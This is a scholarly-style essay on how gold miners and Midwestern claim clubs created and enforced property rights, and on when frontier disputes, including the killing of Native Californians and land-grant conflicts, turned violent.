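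But the game cannot explain why the holder should win. "The newcomer attacks and the holder leaves" would sustain itself just as well, although nobody would then bother to dig a deep hole. Sugden argues that people carry over a rule they know from elsewhere. In passages quoted in *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013), he describes a narrow bridge on his way to work where two cars cannot pass. He guessed, correctly, that whoever was closer had the right of way, by analogy with "first come, first served". This closely resembles Zerbe and Anderson's focal points. A laboratory experiment with human players, reported in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020), fits this explanation. Players coordinated best on "the possessor fights, the intruder yields" when the possessor had earned the asset, as a miner had by digging twelve feet down.

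McDowell's claim that nobody needed to enforce anything is harder to accept. French Camp's law for compelling stubborn losers counts against it, and so does Limbaugh's report on codes that had no such backing. Many miners later recalled that the custom of the pick protected unattended holes even where no community could enforce it. With the owner away, nobody was there to resist, and a thief could have emptied a hole like Petch's in a day and gone before he came back. If miners really left such holes alone, they were obeying something closer to a norm.

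### Everyone a jumper sooner or later

Clay and Wright start from the fact that miners kept changing claims, and treat the rush as a race to find the few very rich ones.

Suppose a miner tries twelve spots in a season and only one is worth keeping. He abandons the other eleven, and most of the time he is hoping that some absent holder has lost the right to a better claim. A rule that forfeits a claim after five idle days might hurt him once, but it helps him for the rest of the season. He therefore has good reason to vote for the rule and to accept it when it goes against him. McDowell had made a similar point using the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people choose fair rules when they do not know which position they will end up in. A miner could imagine taking over someone else's claim as easily as losing his own.

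The code that Poverty Hill, Yorktown and Chili Camp adopted in September 1851 has nine articles. Two limit the size of claims, two limit how many a man may hold, one sets strict rules for marking them, and two require him to be present and working whenever there is water. The other two make exceptions for new discoveries and for ground that others had already worked. Clay and Wright read the code as a statement of what everyone other than the claim's owner was entitled to, and think it hardly amounts to a pledge by property owners to protect one another.

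However, their own account suggests that miners wrote the codes only to add to known customs. If so, the basic right of a man at work in his hole may have needed no article, and a count of articles will exaggerate the concern for jumpers. Their evidence of chronic litigation is also open to question, because the historian they quote, who thought that no industry anywhere had seen as much or as complicated legal activity as western mining, was writing about the whole period from 1849 to 1933. McDowell found that individual surface claims in California, unlike the river projects, were mostly self-regulated. Umbeck adds that when Congress first offered miners legal title in 1866, for $5 an acre and the cost of a survey, they had patented only four claims by the following year. Most miners evidently did not think a federal title was worth the trouble, though state courts had by then been upholding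 their customs for fifteen years.

The race for claims explains obedience best while miners are still finding good ground, because a man who loses a claim minds less if he expects to find another. In the early 1850s the easy gold was running out, and by 1853 a miner named James Carson was complaining that most camps had dropped their old limits and let men buy as many claims as they wanted. New arrivals found the ground taken and had to work for wages. Miners with little hope of a claim of their own did not have this reason to respect anyone else's. If that hope was the main reason miners obeyed the rules, obedience should have weakened from about then.

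### Did it take Americans?

If American ideas of fairness kept the peace, gold rushes among people with other traditions should have gone differently. McDowell's comparison in Cole and Ostrom is the best test so far. Her closest match is the Brazilian rush of the 1980s, which drew more miners and produced more gold than California's. The anthropologist David Cleary, who spent two years among the miners there, found that they very rarely lost a working claim to force, even to a rich and unscrupulous opponent. They often argued over boundaries but hardly ever over who owned a claim. Nobody in these camps had written a code or held a miners' meeting.

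Cleary offered two reasons, though McDowell warns that nobody can verify either. First, an attacker would have to injure or even kill the holder, then face the police and the man's friends and relatives. Second, labourers would refuse to work for the attacker, stores would refuse him credit and neighbours would not lend him fuel or spare parts. The threat of injury and revenge matches the damaging fight in Sugden's account. The boycott is a norm enforced by punishment, which fits Zerbe and Anderson's account better than McDowell's 2004 article.

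Cleary did record one violent eviction. A group pistol-whipped a miner and threw him off his claim after he had used a faked document to take a large area. Nobody helped him. He was unpopular, but Cleary does not say whether that was the reason.

At Serra Pelada, a very rich Brazilian site, government geologists limited each person to one claim and distributed the claims by lot. The miners liked this because it was equal, although sellers soon got round the limit by keeping one per cent of a claim and leaving their name on the title. So Americans were not the only miners who preferred equal shares. This is evidence against the idea that miners needed American culture to keep to their rules, but it does not show that they could have done so without any sense of fairness. McDowell's own guess, that claims began out of respect for the work already put into a hole, depends on a sense of fairness.

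Mount Kare in Papua New Guinea is an even harder test. In 1988 about eight thousand people reached the site within five months. They had had little or no contact with a market economy, and there was no government presence. They worked in holes six to ten feet square, much like the Californians of 1849, and the diggings seem to have been fairly orderly, except that the two largest ethnic groups often fought each other. Nobody left a good record of the rules, but miners made people who brought motorised pumps give them up, which looks like another case of people enforcing fairness without American influence.

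Local ideas did shape the details of the rules. In northern Benin, arbitrators sometimes asked a miner who struck gold in a shaft someone else had abandoned to compensate the earlier digger. California's miners never compromised in this way. Benin's miners almost never appealed, and the anthropologist Tilo Grätz thinks this was partly because they could move to another shaft and did not want to waste time on lawsuits (the last row of the table above).

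The result is different where one party is much stronger than everyone else. Some Brazilian landowners in remote areas hire enough gunmen to keep independent miners out. They make their workers sell them the gold and search the workers as they leave. Cleary called these closed diggings the most violent and unstable of all. Usually, no owner is strong enough to keep miners out. In 2001 about 68,000 independent miners were working on mining companies' land in Indonesia, and one company left the country with a loss of $42 million. Small equal claims seem to appear when a crowd arrives that nobody can shut out, and this part of Umbeck's argument about force holds up well in the comparison.

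The sample is small and somewhat biased. Australia and Canada borrowed their claim systems from California, so they are not independent cases. The anthropologists who studied the other cases were mostly interested in things other than property.

### What would separate the explanations

The four explanations largely answer different questions, so they can all be true. Umbeck's account of costs and gains helps explain when a camp bothered to write rules. Sugden's convention explains why a man kept walking when he saw somebody in a hole. Shared ideas explain why the first comer won and why Americans settled matters by vote and jury, and the race for rich ground explains the time limits. Clay and Wright accept part of the other explanations, granting that rights were in one sense relatively secure, as Umbeck argued, and that norms of fairness supported them.

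Either force or a belief in fairness could explain equal shares of ground, because men of equal strength who fight over it will end up with roughly equal shares, and men who believe in equality will vote for them. The two explanations can be tested where miners shared a culture but were not equally strong, such as where a company of twenty worked next to a man on his own. If Umbeck is right that force decided the shares, the company should have ended up with more ground per head. Most codes set the same limit per person whatever the size of his party, which supports the fairness explanation. But a lone miner could also call on the rest of the district for help, so equal limits could reflect force too. Claim books that show how much ground large companies actually held would be better evidence.

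McDowell disagrees with Zerbe and Anderson about whether the rules depended on neighbours who cared. Diaries from remote ravines could help settle this. If miners dug out unguarded holes when nobody was near but left them alone in a busy camp, the neighbours were keeping them to the rules. Bayard Taylor, a travel writer, reported that in 1849 a man who left a shovel in a dry ravine was "safe from trespass" for months, but McDowell thinks Taylor may have meant only that nobody stole the shovel.

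Sale prices could show how secure claims were, since a buyer who expects to lose a claim will not pay much for it. In Umbeck's theory, the price equals the value of the ground minus the cost of defending it. Petch's buyer paid $150 for a hole that had produced $398 that day. This was a steep discount only if the buyer thought plenty of gold was left, and he did not record his estimate. A much better test would compare the prices on a set of bills of sale, which codes like Jackass Gulch's required, with the gold the buyers later dug up.

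## How did settlers' claim clubs work, and what happened when government arrived?

Squatters who farmed in the Midwest needed years to recoup the work they put into clearing and fencing their land, and in the meantime a stranger could legally buy it. Most gold miners avoided this problem because they could exhaust a claim in weeks and carry the gold away.

The federal government sold public land in fixed steps. It ended the Indians' right to the land by treaty, sent surveyors to mark out townships six miles square, and then held an auction with a minimum price of $1.25 an acre. Anyone could later buy unsold land at that minimum. Settlers did not wait for these steps. Benjamin Shambaugh, an Iowa historian, writes in *Squatter Constitutions* that more than 10,000 squatters had settled in the Iowa country by 1836, when the surveys began. The first auctions there came two years later. A buyer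 at the auction owed the squatter nothing for his cabin or ploughed fields.

Suppose a family has settled on 160 acres that would sell for $2.50 an acre, or $400, as wild land, and the family's work has added $300 to its value. If two strangers both want the farm, they will bid it up to about $700, so the family must either pay the government for its own work or leave and lose it. Ninian Edwards, governor of Illinois Territory, argued in 1812 that the United States would not wish to receive more than the land was worth unimproved, which here is $400. Settlers wanted to pay the minimum, $200. Much of the later dispute about their methods concerns the difference between these two prices.

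### The Claim Association of Johnson County

A claim club was an association of settlers who protected one another's holdings on public land before they had legal title. *History of Public Land Law Development* (Paul Gates, 1968) describes how loose pacts between neighbours gradually acquired constitutions, officers and registers between 1824 and 1836. The best-known club was in Johnson County, Iowa. The territorial legislature placed the new capital there in the winter of 1838–39, and the settlers feared that speculators would follow. They adopted a constitution on 9 March 1839, and 282 people signed it, according to *In Defense of Claims* (Fred Battell, 1939). One of them was the territorial governor, Robert Lucas. The members elected the county sheriff, S. C. Trowbridge, as their first president.

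The text survives as the *Constitution and Laws for the Government of the Citizens of Johnson County*. Any white male over eighteen could join by signing. To hold a claim, a member marked its lines with stakes or cuts in the trees, put his initials at each corner and registered it within ten days. The recorder could charge 25 cents to enter a claim, 50 cents for a deed and 12½ cents to let someone look at the book. William Harris's entry describes a 320-acre claim bounded by "a certain Oak Tree", two stakes and a bur oak.

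The members protected themselves against newcomers better than the miners had. On the California river bar, latecomers without claims had outvoted the claim holders. In Johnson County, only claim holders who lived in the county could vote on the rules. Changing a rule took three-fifths of those present at a meeting in February or August, and no majority could change the limit of 480 acres a person.

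That limit covered only the land a man claimed for himself. The founders added that buying someone else's claim did not use up his right to make one. A buyer only had to state on his honour what he had paid and that the sale was not a way round the limit. According to an early complaint on the genealogy site IAGenWeb, settlers elsewhere in Iowa had already come to believe that a man could make only one claim but buy as many as he pleased, and a few men with money then bought up a large number and held them at high prices. The Johnson County rules also did not require residents to farm their claims. Only members from outside the county had to spend money on theirs, $50 every six months, whereas most mining codes took ground away from anyone who stopped working it.

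A member who thought someone had intruded on his land went to any one of seven elected judges. The judge set a time and place and sent a marshal to summon the other party, the witnesses and enough judges to form a court of five. If three of the five agreed, their decision was final. Witnesses testified under oath. The court could make both sides deposit money for its costs, and a man who refused to pay could lose the case for that alone. The marshals could call on other members to help enforce a judgment.

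That November, about sixty members marched to a cabin that a man named Crawford had built on the claim of a member, William Sturgis, and surrounded it. Sturgis offered to pay Crawford for his labour if he left. Crawford refused, so the members took the cabin apart in fifteen minutes. He rebuilt it and moved in with his family, but when the members marched out again, he came to terms. Battell found only one other punishment on record, the whipping of a claim jumper named Berryhill. In July 1842 the members also pledged not to trade or keep company with anyone who refused to respect a settler's claim.

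Crawford had a legal case, since Sturgis did not own the land either. He went to court without success, which is unsurprising because the county sheriff was also the club's president.

### Half an hour at Dubuque

The club existed mainly for the day of the sale. For the auction at Dubuque on 3 August 1840, the members elected a bidder and an assistant for two townships, one of which contained Iowa City. Cyrus Sanders, a member, described how the crier, who ran the auction, invited both men onto the platform and held one side of their map. At each tract marked with a settler's name, the crier struck his hammer and gave the name to the clerk. The claimants stood silently in a tight half-circle in front of him. He finished both townships in less than thirty minutes. Two full townships hold 576 tracts of 80 acres, so he went through about one every three seconds.

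The procedure also helped keep the members together. They paid only after the crier had finished, so nobody had secured his own farm while his neighbours' land was still for sale.

All this was illegal. An act of March 1830 threatened severe punishment for anyone who combined with others to prevent competitive bidding. Before the sale at Burlington, Iowa, in 1838, the land officers read the act aloud, and a contemporary remembered "a silent smile on the settlers' faces". Every claimed tract whose claimant could pay then sold for $1.25 an acre. Gates found that some competition for eleven tracts no settler had claimed raised the price as high as $2.86.

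Outsiders stayed quiet because they were afraid. In northern Illinois in 1835, settlers agreed to knock down any speculator who bid on a settler's farm and to share the cost if a court fined the man who hit him. They expected few fines because the jurors would be their neighbours. In 1833, three years after the 1830 act, Elijah Hayward, who ran the federal Land Office, wrote that where a large population had agreed not to bid against one another, it was "futile to attempt to counteract such combinations".

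Claim clubs could not provide the money settlers needed to buy their land. A settler with 160 acres needed $200 in coin or approved banknotes on a fixed day. J. A. Swisher's *The First Land Sales* describes lenders who gathered at the Iowa land offices, bought farms in their own names and promised to deed them to the settlers two years later, for perhaps twice the price. The clubs therefore stopped speculators from bidding but not from lending. In 1848, settlers in Marion County, Iowa, tried a harsher approach. Donnel's *Pioneers of Marion County* records their resolution that anyone who bought a settler's claim from the government must deed it back to him at once and wait three years, without interest, for the money.

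### Farmers or speculators?

Shambaugh saw the clubs as frontier democracy. In his account, they limited what one man could hold, gave equal security to all genuine settlers, sent disputes to regular courts and did their business in open meetings. He thought more than a hundred had existed in territorial Iowa.

Another Iowa historian, Allan Bogue, re-examined the evidence in 1958 and could confirm only 26 clubs. Three registers had survived, from Johnson County, Poweshiek County and Fort Dodge, and he checked them man by man against the county land records. Richards and Swierenga summarise his findings in *The Fort Dodge Claim Club, 1855-1856*. Members claimed more than the 160 acres that federal law allowed, traded claims freely and seldom took up their land when the government office opened. Sometimes they gathered to keep farmers off vacant land that a fellow member was holding for profit.

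Fort Dodge is the clearest case. Its 255 members registered more than 83,000 acres, about 320 each. They did not have to live on their claims, and could hold one with a notice and four logs laid as a foundation. Fifty-eight members sold all or part of their claims before the government sales, and only 68 bought any of their land from the government. The rest were not necessarily speculators, since some may have planned to farm but failed to raise the $400 that 320 acres cost. But Charles Richards, a lawyer who lived there, recalled in 1896 that most members were speculators and land agents who never expected to live on their claims.

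In the spring of 1856 two men named Busey and Carr settled on club land with their families, and the federal land officers accepted their filings over the objections of the club's lawyer. Nearly all the club's members then marched out to remove them. Carr and his wife stood in their doorway with guns and said only that they would shoot, and the members withdrew. They went on to Busey's cabin, got close by talking to him, and tarred, feathered and whipped him. A court convicted four of the leaders, but the judge imposed only a nominal fine. This account comes from Richards, who had been Carr's lawyer and was writing from memory forty years later. He was hardly neutral, but the club's register supports him on who the members were.

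Fort Dodge's club was also a late one. An 1841 law had given families the right to buy 160 acres if they lived on the land, so the people who still needed a club in 1855 were more likely to be those who wanted extra land or didn't plan to live on it. Johnson County's club began before that law, and its members had more to fear. But Gates doubts that farmers and speculators were sharply distinct. Most settlers wanted to gamble a little on rising prices, and many claimed two or three quarter sections in the hope of selling one. He also thinks that far more squatters were struggling to survive than were greedy.

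Donnel, who admired the clubs, knew that some settlers in Marion County made "pretend" claims to so much ground that a buyer could hardly find a free lot. They then demanded money from anyone who bought the land. When J. C. Donnell and a man named Brown bought some of it, the club followed them to the next town. Donnell signed a note for $35 and eventually paid half. Brown refused to pay and left, apparently unharmed.

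### Who paid for the cheap land

Bogue found that claim clubs hurt settlers who arrived late. In *The Political Economy of the American Frontier* (2013), Ilia Murtazashvili argues that the federal Treasury also lost out. He agrees that the clubs stood in for the state by creating property rights where it had not yet done so. But he thinks settlers also built them to get government land for less than it was worth, and that the clubs' success shaped the law.

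His chapter *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights* describes how they did it. Squatters made public land expensive to guard, and clubs could deter hostile candidates and unwelcome settlers. They also rigged the auctions, which he considers their most effective method because it required no change in the law. Between 1828 and 1838 the government sold about 50 million acres at an average of $1.25 an acre, the minimum price. If the land was worth $5 an acre, he estimates that buyers gained more than $300 million.

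The arithmetic doesn't support that total. A gain of $3.75 on each of 50 million acres is about $188 million, and the $5 an acre behind that gain is an assumption. A sale at the $1.25 minimum doesn't prove collusion either, because land was often plentiful enough to sell for that without any threats, and buyers could get unsold land at the same price after an auction. The eleven contested tracts at Burlington are better evidence that claimed land was worth more than the minimum, since settlers had presumably taken the best ground first. On that evidence clubs did cost the Treasury money, but nobody knows how much.

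Murtazashvili also argues that clubs caused Congress to give squatters legal rights, partly on the grounds that the clubs came first. Whether they did depends on what counts as a club. Congress had passed 24 special acts for squatters by 1820, before the formal associations that Gates describes, but Murtazashvili counts organised squatters as far back as the 1770s. He concedes that isolating the clubs' influence on votes in Congress would take data on which districts had them, and nobody has collected it.

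Despite these doubts, one of his points holds up. Congress kept pardoning squatters, though each pardon was supposed to be the last. An 1830 act, for example, was meant to run for one year and let people who had cultivated public land in 1829 buy up to 160 acres at the minimum price. The head of the Land Office warned that it would encourage squatting, but Congress passed similar acts in 1832, 1834, 1838 and 1840. According to Gates, as soon as Congress forgave one group of settlers, others appeared farther out.

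### What Congress took from the clubs

In September 1841, the U.S. Congress made preemption, the right to buy land before anyone else can, permanent through the *Act to appropriate the proceeds of the sales of the public lands*, usually called the Preemption Act. The act adopted the squatters' main principle, that the first person to settle on a piece of land should be able to buy it at the minimum price, but it left out much of what the clubs had been doing.

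| | Johnson County club, 1839 | Preemption Act, 1841 |
|---|---|---|
| Most land per person | 480 acres by claim, more by purchase | 160 acres |
| Living on the land | Not required | Required, in a house on the land |
| Selling before title | Allowed and recorded | Void |
| Who could claim | White males over 18, and some younger | Family heads, widows and single men over 21, if citizens or applying to be |
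| Who settled disputes | Elected judges | Federal land officers, with appeal to the Treasury secretary |

A claimant also had to swear that he had not settled the land to sell it on speculation, and had to pay before the day of the auction. The act applied only to surveyed land. Clubs were still useful to settlers who had moved ahead of the surveyors, wanted to sell a claim, or needed more time to find the money, and clubs continued through the 1850s.

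Territories and states had been more willing to recognize claims. Indiana in 1834, Wisconsin in 1836 and Iowa in 1839 made sales of claims binding even though neither buyer nor seller owned the land. California's Civil Practice Act of 1851 did something similar for miners by bringing their customs into the state courts. Laws like these could settle which of two trespassers had the better right, but they could not bind the federal government, which still owned the land.

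Congress had excluded land with known mines from the Preemption Act, so California's miners had no route to federal title until 1866. Morriss, Meiners and Dorchak (2006) argue in *Hardrock Homesteads* that by then private claims were so well established that Congress had little choice but to ratify them. Congress ratified lode claims in 1866 and placer claims in 1870, then combined the rules in the General Mining Law of 1872, which still governs metal mining on federal land. Under that law, anyone who finds a valuable deposit and takes the required steps has a right to it, and officials cannot refuse. The law originally required $100 worth of work on each claim every year, a rule derived from the camps' work requirement. But it lets one person hold many claims, whereas most early mining codes had limited the number, which spread the minerals among more people.

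Scholars still dispute whether this was a giveaway. Morriss and colleagues, who want to keep the law, argue that miners earn the minerals by searching for them, and that critics count only the searches that succeed. Murtazashvili calls the land grants to miners, ranchers and loggers corporate welfare.

### Did people obey because they expected the law to follow?

The clubs' success is weaker evidence that private rules can last without a state if settlers expected Congress to honour their claims eventually, and some clearly did. One club's preamble, printed by the State Historical Society of Wisconsin, cites earlier grants of preemption as proof that settling public land was "in accordance with the best wishes of Government". The Marion County settlers wrote in 1848 that both the citizens and the laws of Iowa had respected claims of 320 acres. Congress had passed 39 acts forgiving squatters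 by 1837, so the expectation was reasonable.

Claim prices also support this. A man who bought an unimproved claim got no title or crops, only a place in the queue to buy the land at $1.25 an acre. That place was worth something only if the sale happened and the club controlled it. Members respected the register because they expected both, and the same expectation gave speculators a reason to fill it with claims.

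But settlers did not need a promise from Congress. In February 1841 a Burlington newspaper, which Gates quotes, called the coming preemption law unnecessary because "neighborhood law" already protected settlers just as well. It welcomed the bill mainly for legalising what everybody was doing. Before 1841 the clubs only had to expect that the government would hold its auction and not enforce its rule against collusion. That is a weaker expectation than ratification, but it still depends on a state, because the clubs needed one to issue the deeds.

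Claim clubs probably needed much more organisation than the miners' custom of leaving alone a hole with another man's pick in it because squatters faced a different kind of rival. Two miners could settle by habit which of them would walk away, but a squatter's rival was a stranger who could legally buy the land at a public sale on a date the president had announced. To stop him, the neighbours had to turn up together with a list of their claims. Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili's *Bandits Within the State* argues more generally that claim clubs replaced informal norms of first possession and were not a spontaneous order.

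The Fort Dodge club collapsed after its members lost the expectation of official approval. Its rules let members hold 320 acres without living there. Once the land officers had accepted Busey's and Carr's filings, members knew that federal law would back a resident family against them. Many disapproved of the attack on Busey and withdrew, and the convictions ended the club. Those who wanted to farm moved onto their claims and made the improvements the law required. The approaching government sale would soon have ended the club anyway, so its collapse is only partial evidence that the rules had depended on hopes of official approval.

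The expectation of later legal title mattered less in the goldfields. Hardly any miners took up federal title when Congress first offered it, and most early claims were too short-lived for title to matter. In 1849 miners had no earlier pardons to rely on and some reason to fear the opposite, since senators were debating whether to sell the mines. Colonel Mason had told them he would leave them alone, which was all they needed from the government. The companies that invested in dams and ditches from the early 1850s may have relied on more than that, because California's courts were already enforcing the miners' customs by then.

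## When did frontier rules give way to violence?

Miners and squatters mostly settled who owned what without fighting, yet the American West has a reputation for killing. Scholars disagree about whether that reputation is deserved, and whether the killings had much to do with property. The game between a claim's holder and a newcomer predicts that people will stop respecting a rule once the prize is worth more than they are likely to lose in a fight.

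### How many people died

The economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill think the West was much more orderly than legend suggests. Anderson and Hill (2004), in *The Not So Wild, Wild West*, stress the institutions that helped people on the frontier cooperate. They had made the same case in a 1979 essay, which Mises Daily later republished under the book's title. The essay cites the historian Robert Dykstra, who counted 45 homicides in five Kansas cattle towns between 1870 and 1885, an average of 1.5 per town in each cattle-trading season. Only two of the towns ever had five killings in a single year.

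McGrath (1989), in *Violence and Lawlessness on the Western Frontier*, studied two small mining towns in the mountains east of the Sierra Nevada, Aurora in Nevada and Bodie in California. He found 31 killings in Bodie between 1878 and 1882, but left out a highwayman shot by a stagecoach guard and a bystander hit by a stray bullet. The other 29 come to 5.8 a year in a town of about 5,000 people, or 116 per 100,000 people a year.

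McGrath compared this with rates from other places, most of which he took from other historians.

| Place | Years | Homicides per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego County, California | 1871–75 | 117 |
| Bodie, California | 1878–82 | 116 |
| Nevada County, California | 1851–56 | 83 |
| Aurora, Nevada | 1861–65 | 64 |
| Detroit | 1986 | 59.1 |
| United States | 1986 | 8.6 |
| Boston | 1880–82 | 3.8 (arrests) |
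| Philadelphia | 1874–80 | 3.7 (indictments) |

The figures for Boston and Philadelphia are too low because they leave out killings that led to no charges, but McGrath thinks Philadelphia's true rate was no more than about 10.

Dykstra objects that small populations make these rates meaningless. In his example, reported in HowStuffWorks' *The Wild, Wild West Was Really the Mild, Mild West*, one person was killed in Dodge City in 1880 out of 996 residents, a rate of 100.4 per 100,000. That is three times Miami's rate of 32.7 a century later, when 515 people were killed there. If nobody had been killed in Dodge City that year, its rate would have been zero.

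The objection holds for a single killing in a single year, but it is much weaker for 29 killings over five years. If the killings were independent, chance alone could easily have put Bodie's rate anywhere from about 78 to 167. Even the bottom of that range is more than seven times the highest plausible figure for Philadelphia.

Historians can also reduce the problem by pooling places, as Roth did in *Homicide Rates in the American West* with data from cattle towns, mining towns and counties in several states. He estimates that an adult who lived in Dodge City from 1876 to 1885 had at least a 1 in 61 chance of being murdered there. In a passage that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Homicidal Was the Old West?*, he puts the rate in southern and central California at between 60 and 70 homicides per 100,000 adults a year, about seven times the American rate when he wrote.

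Roth's estimates assume that the places historians have studied were typical of those they haven't. The rates also depend on who is counted in the population. Roth puts Dodge City's homicide rate at 165 or more per 100,000 adults, while McGrath, using Dykstra's average and assuming 3,000 residents of all ages, gets 50. Neither population may include the cowboys who filled the town each summer, which would make both rates too high. But only a very large error would bring them down to the level of an eastern city, so Anderson and Hill are probably wrong if they mean that few people in the West killed each other.

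Their claims about property are better supported. McGrath found that men in Bodie and Aurora occasionally fought over women, mining property or politics, but mostly over insults and who was the better man. One man in Bodie died in a gunfight that started when a friend playfully grabbed his coat and tore the lapel. Crawford (1985), reviewing McGrath's earlier book on the two towns, pointed out that San Diego County had been just as deadly. San Diego was not a gold camp, so this suggests the killings had little to do with mining claims.

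Theft was rare. Bodie had 84 robberies per 100,000 people a year, about the same as McGrath's estimate for Boston, and its burglary rate was about a fifth of Boston's. Highwaymen's behavior fits the prediction well. Some stagecoaches left Bodie with gold and silver worth $5 million or more in 1980s money, but nobody ever attacked one, because each carried two or more guards with rifles and shotguns. Robbers instead stopped unguarded coaches, where they usually took only the express box and left the passengers alone, apparently because robbing passengers might have provoked vigilantes.

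### Miners whom the rules left out

Americans seldom fought one another over claims, but they respected foreigners' claims far less. McDowell notes in her chapter for Cole and Ostrom that Americans used force to expel other ethnic groups. The modern gold rushes she studied also had little violence except between miners of different tribes or ethnicities.

Mexicans and Chileans were among the first foreigners to reach the diggings, and many were experienced miners. As the camps filled up in 1849, Americans began ordering them to leave. In December, American miners tried to expel a group of Chileans from a gulch near Mokelumne Hill. The Chileans got a warrant from a judge in Stockton, which nobody in the diggings was willing to enforce for them, and arrested several of the Americans themselves. Two Americans died in the raid. Other Americans then freed the prisoners, put the Chileans on trial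 in a miners' court and executed three of them.

In April 1850 the state legislature required every foreign miner to buy a licence for $20 a month, whether or not he had found any gold. In May several thousand Mexicans, Chileans and Frenchmen gathered in the town of Sonora to protest, and armed Americans from the nearby camps marched in to break it up. Thousands of foreign miners left the area that summer. Storekeepers who had lost their customers complained, and the legislature repealed the licence tax in 1851. The next year it passed a smaller one, at first $3 a month, which fell mainly on the Chinese.

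Chinese miners often worked ground that Americans had given up as exhausted. This gave them some protection, since their claims were hardly worth taking, and officials had a reason to tolerate them because they paid the tax. Even so, several camps voted to keep them out. In 1854 California's highest court ruled that Chinese witnesses could not testify against white people, so a white man who drove a Chinese miner off his claim ran little legal risk unless another white person would testify against him.

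The prediction therefore explains the expulsions fairly well once it takes account of who was fighting whom. Two Americans competing for a claim were about equally likely to get hurt, and each could call on the camp for help. An American who attacked a Chilean had the support of the camp and, later, the legislature. Attacking foreigners carried little risk even when their claims weren't especially rich, and the crowding of 1849 and 1850 made more Americans want those claims.

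Only some of the written codes reflect this hostility. Few early Californian codes restricted foreign miners, but Limbaugh found that most early codes from the 1860s in Bannack and Boise Basin, further north, reserved claims for American citizens. He also cites James Stewart's study of 25 camps in California, Colorado and Montana, which concluded that miners were more likely to follow their codes in small camps and in culturally uniform ones. Miners in such camps may have shared ideas about fairness, as Zerbe and Anderson would expect, or they may simply have found it easier to punish one another.

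Bodie is a partial counterexample. About half its people came from abroad, 350 of them from China, yet McGrath found no organised violence against the Chinese or the Mexicans. He points out that both groups carried weapons and were prepared to use them. But Bodie's gold was in lodes owned by companies that hired men to work them, so driving out a Chinese neighbour would not have given anyone a claim.

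### The killing of Native Californians

Indians made up most of the diggers in the summer of 1848, but within a year newcomers were killing them in the central mines. USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* summarises a 2016 lecture by Madley, a historian who has counted killings across California. He estimates that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Native Californians from 1846 to 1873, probably more, and carried out 370 massacres. California's Indian population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 over the same period. The killings he counted equal roughly 8 to 13 per cent of that fall. Disease, starvation, exposure and forced removal caused much of the rest.

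Even the lower estimate amounts to about 340 people a year. That is more than 220 per 100,000 of the original population of 150,000, about twice Bodie's rate. The rate would be higher if it accounted for the shrinking population.

Most of this violence had nothing to do with disputes over particular claims. Indians killed two white ranchers in northern California in late 1849, and by the following May vigilantes and soldiers had killed at least 1,000 Indians. The first Indians they killed worked on farms and ranches in the Napa and Sonoma valleys. Soldiers may have killed 800 people in one day at Clear Lake. Authorities arrested eight of the vigilantes, but the California Supreme Court released them on bail and nobody prosecuted them.

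The state made these attacks safer and cheaper. In 1850 the legislature barred Indians from voting, serving on juries and testifying in court. In 1851 the governor told the legislature that a "war of extermination" would continue until the Indians had died out. California's governors called out or authorised at least 24 militia expeditions between 1850 and 1861, which killed at least 1,342 people, according to Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*. The journalist Erin Blakemore cites Madley's estimate that the state spent about $1.7 million on the killing. In 1861 Congress paid for operations against the Indians.

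Native Californians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians in the same years, so at least six Native Californians died for every newcomer they killed. The attackers therefore suffered few of the deaths and paid little of the expense. This fits the prediction, but the prediction does not explain why anyone wanted to kill unarmed farm workers, who held no gold claims. Some of the killing was over land and some was revenge, but part of it came from a wish to be rid of Indians altogether. The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide* quotes an 1850 newspaper that described the miners as united in "the work of extermination".

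Historians generally agree that the word genocide applies to at least some times and places in early California. Some, including Michael Magliari, doubt that it applies to all or even most Native communities, and Alan Taylor has objected to using it for the period at all. They disagree mostly about how to define the word and how far officials intended the destruction, rather than about whether the massacres happened.

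The Mises Daily essay's case for a peaceful West covers only what it calls the "nonindigenous, white population", and it attributes the long conflict between Indians and settlers to the lack of any shared idea of who owned what. That explanation is insufficient. Sutter reached an agreement with the Indians near his mill in early 1848, so such deals were possible, but newcomers had little reason to seek more of them when the government would pay for force instead. Murtazashvili, in *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands*, argues that the federal government enforced property rights selectively, giving white settlers secure title while it forced Indian nations onto reservations. If he is right, the peace among settlers and the violence against Indians resulted partly from the same policy.

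### Two titles to the same land

Settlers in California also fought over farmland, and both sides often had a plausible claim to it. Spain and Mexico had granted about 750 tracts, covering more than twelve million acres of the best coastal and valley land, mainly for cattle ranching. The United States promised to respect these grants in the 1848 peace treaty. But many grants had vague boundaries, and an 1851 law required every owner to prove his title before a commission, with appeals as far as the U.S. Supreme Court. The process took seventeen years on average.

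Thousands of Americans settled on these ranches in the meantime. If the courts rejected a grant, the land would become public, and a squatter could then buy his farm under the Preemption Act. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, collected every case of rural squatting she could find in newspapers, letters, court files and local histories. She found squatters on 71 of 750 grants and violence on 14 of those 71, or 25 if threats and armed standoffs are included.

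Clay then found that, among the grants with squatters, violence was more likely in counties where land was worth more or where more people lived. This is the most direct evidence for the prediction in any of these cases, but it rests on only 14 violent episodes and on county averages for land value, because she did not know what each ranch was worth. Violence was also more common further from San Francisco, which the prediction does not explain. Clay suggests that squatting in remote places may have been recorded only when somebody got hurt. Threats did not vary with the value of land, perhaps because they were easy to make.

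The prize alone cannot explain the violence, though, because owners and squatters would both have gained from a deal. With a lease, a squatter could have planted crops without fear of eviction, and the owner would have had some rent. Thomas Larkin, a prominent landowner, offered leases at a nominal rent on his ranches, but most squatters turned them down. Clay found leases on only 13 of the 71 grants, and only a few squatters on those grants had signed them.

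Some squatters probably hoped to get the land without paying Larkin. Others were afraid of their neighbours. Michael McClellan, who lived on one of Larkin's ranches, wrote that nearly everyone around him had become his enemy because he accepted Larkin's title. Neighbours protected miners' claims in the goldfields, but here they enforced the squatters' side of a dispute. Clay also thinks many squatters sincerely believed that such enormous grants were un-American and that the land should be public.

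This made it hard to rely on the convention that a newcomer gives way to the holder. The owner had a grant from the Mexican government, and the squatter had a house, a fence and a field. Each could think of himself as the holder and the other as the intruder, so both could decide to stand firm.

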